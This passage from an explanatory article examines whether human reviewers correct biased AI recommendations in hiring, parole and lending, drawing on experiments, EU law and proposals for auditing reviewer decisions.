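The recruiters did not remove the imbalance. In 74 of 87 job categories, they still contacted men at a higher rate than women, even in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs. Some of this gap could reflect differences in experience or in the jobs on offer. Still, unlike many reviewers, Jobindex's recruiters could compare many candidates and look for people the model had left out.

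### Warnings, explanations and training

Warnings can reduce automation bias, at least when people can check the answer themselves. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, ran three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased by comparing the amounts of dark and light cells. Most had help from a model that made systematic errors. They then classified 25 more images alone, which tested whether they had picked up the model's bias.

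People were less likely to copy the model's errors when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to adopt the model's bias. But in the third experiment, people who were warned and had the model's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

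A hiring bias is harder to catch than these errors. Anyone could find the mistake by looking closely at an image, but a résumé doesn't show how the model would have treated the same person under another name. The lasting effect is also worrying, because a recruiter who absorbed a model's bias might keep applying it after the employer replaces the model.

Experiments on explanations have had mixed results. Vicente and Matute cite a review of many experiments that found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested charts that showed a model's bias between groups. They asked 48 people to make parole decisions. The average gap between a participant's rates of denying parole to Black and white prisoners was 27 percentage points when participants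 decided alone, 19 with AI advice, and 14 with both advice and charts.

Chance alone could explain this improvement. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with charts, and the researchers counted a gap in either direction as positive. A person who tossed a coin for every prisoner would also show a gap, which would shrink as the number of tosses grew. If half the decisions were about each race, the expected gaps would be 27, 20 and 14 points, almost exactly what the experiment found. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation ruled out the unequal numbers of decisions as a problem, but it is hard to see how it could have. The result is therefore not good evidence that the charts work.

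Evidence that bias training helps is tentative. Half of the Washington participants took an Implicit Association Test, which some employers use in training, before they chose candidates. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first increased choices that went against racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024), some of the 99 bias-prone participants received AI guidance on making fair decisions. The guidance led participants to reconsider their criteria, although several doubted that the AI was fair.

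### What the law expects of reviewers

European law relies heavily on human review. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or reduce risks to fundamental rights, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. *Better together* notes that the EU's Court of Justice has also linked fairness to human intervention. The British government, in its AI Playbook, tells officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages.

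These rules give an organisation a reason to appoint a reviewer, but Vicente and Matute note that EU law doesn't specify what adequate supervision involves or what skills the reviewer needs. NIST's 2022 paper on bias warned against assuming that human control will remedy a system's bias. The experiments support that warning. In both hiring experiments, an employer could have shown that a person made every final choice, but the model still changed which groups were chosen.

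*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that showing people a recommendation can change how much evidence they require before saying yes, even when their overall performance stays the same. Checking the accuracy of reviewers' decisions would therefore not be enough to detect this change.

### What reviewers can do, and what they need to see

Keeping people involved is useful because a reviewer can correct a wrong income figure, consider an unusual career break, or hear an appeal from someone with new information. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues that human judgement is indispensable for ambiguous loan applications. Wilson and colleagues also want to keep people in hiring decisions, because people are flexible and can be held accountable. An applicant can demand reasons from a named person who has the power to change the result.

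Appeals are a poor way to find a bias. Applicants who gained from it have no reason to appeal, and those it hurt usually don't know that it affected them. The person who hears an appeal could run the file through the model again with a different name, but a single changed answer might be due to chance.

Someone has to examine many decisions together to detect a pattern. Twenty reviewers who each handle 450 files a year would together handle enough files in one year for a good chance of finding the 3-point gap. The organisation would need to compare approval rates for similarly qualified people in each group, separately for each kind of job or loan, and run matched-pair tests on the model. Reviewers don't have to know anyone's group. Jobindex hid gender from its recruiters, and the researchers later worked it out from registration data and first names.

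The records should include the model's recommendation as well as the final decision, so that the organisation can tell whether review narrowed a gap or widened it. Careless review can also narrow a gap. Suppose a model recommends 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and reviewers reverse one recommendation in ten at random. The final rates will be 50% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8 even though nobody noticed any bias. The organisation therefore also has to check whether the reversals were good decisions.

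Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring these reversals for bias and telling reviewers how their decisions turn out, which the professionals they interviewed also wanted. An employer could also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's recommendation. This would show how often it changes their minds and which applicants gain or lose when it does.
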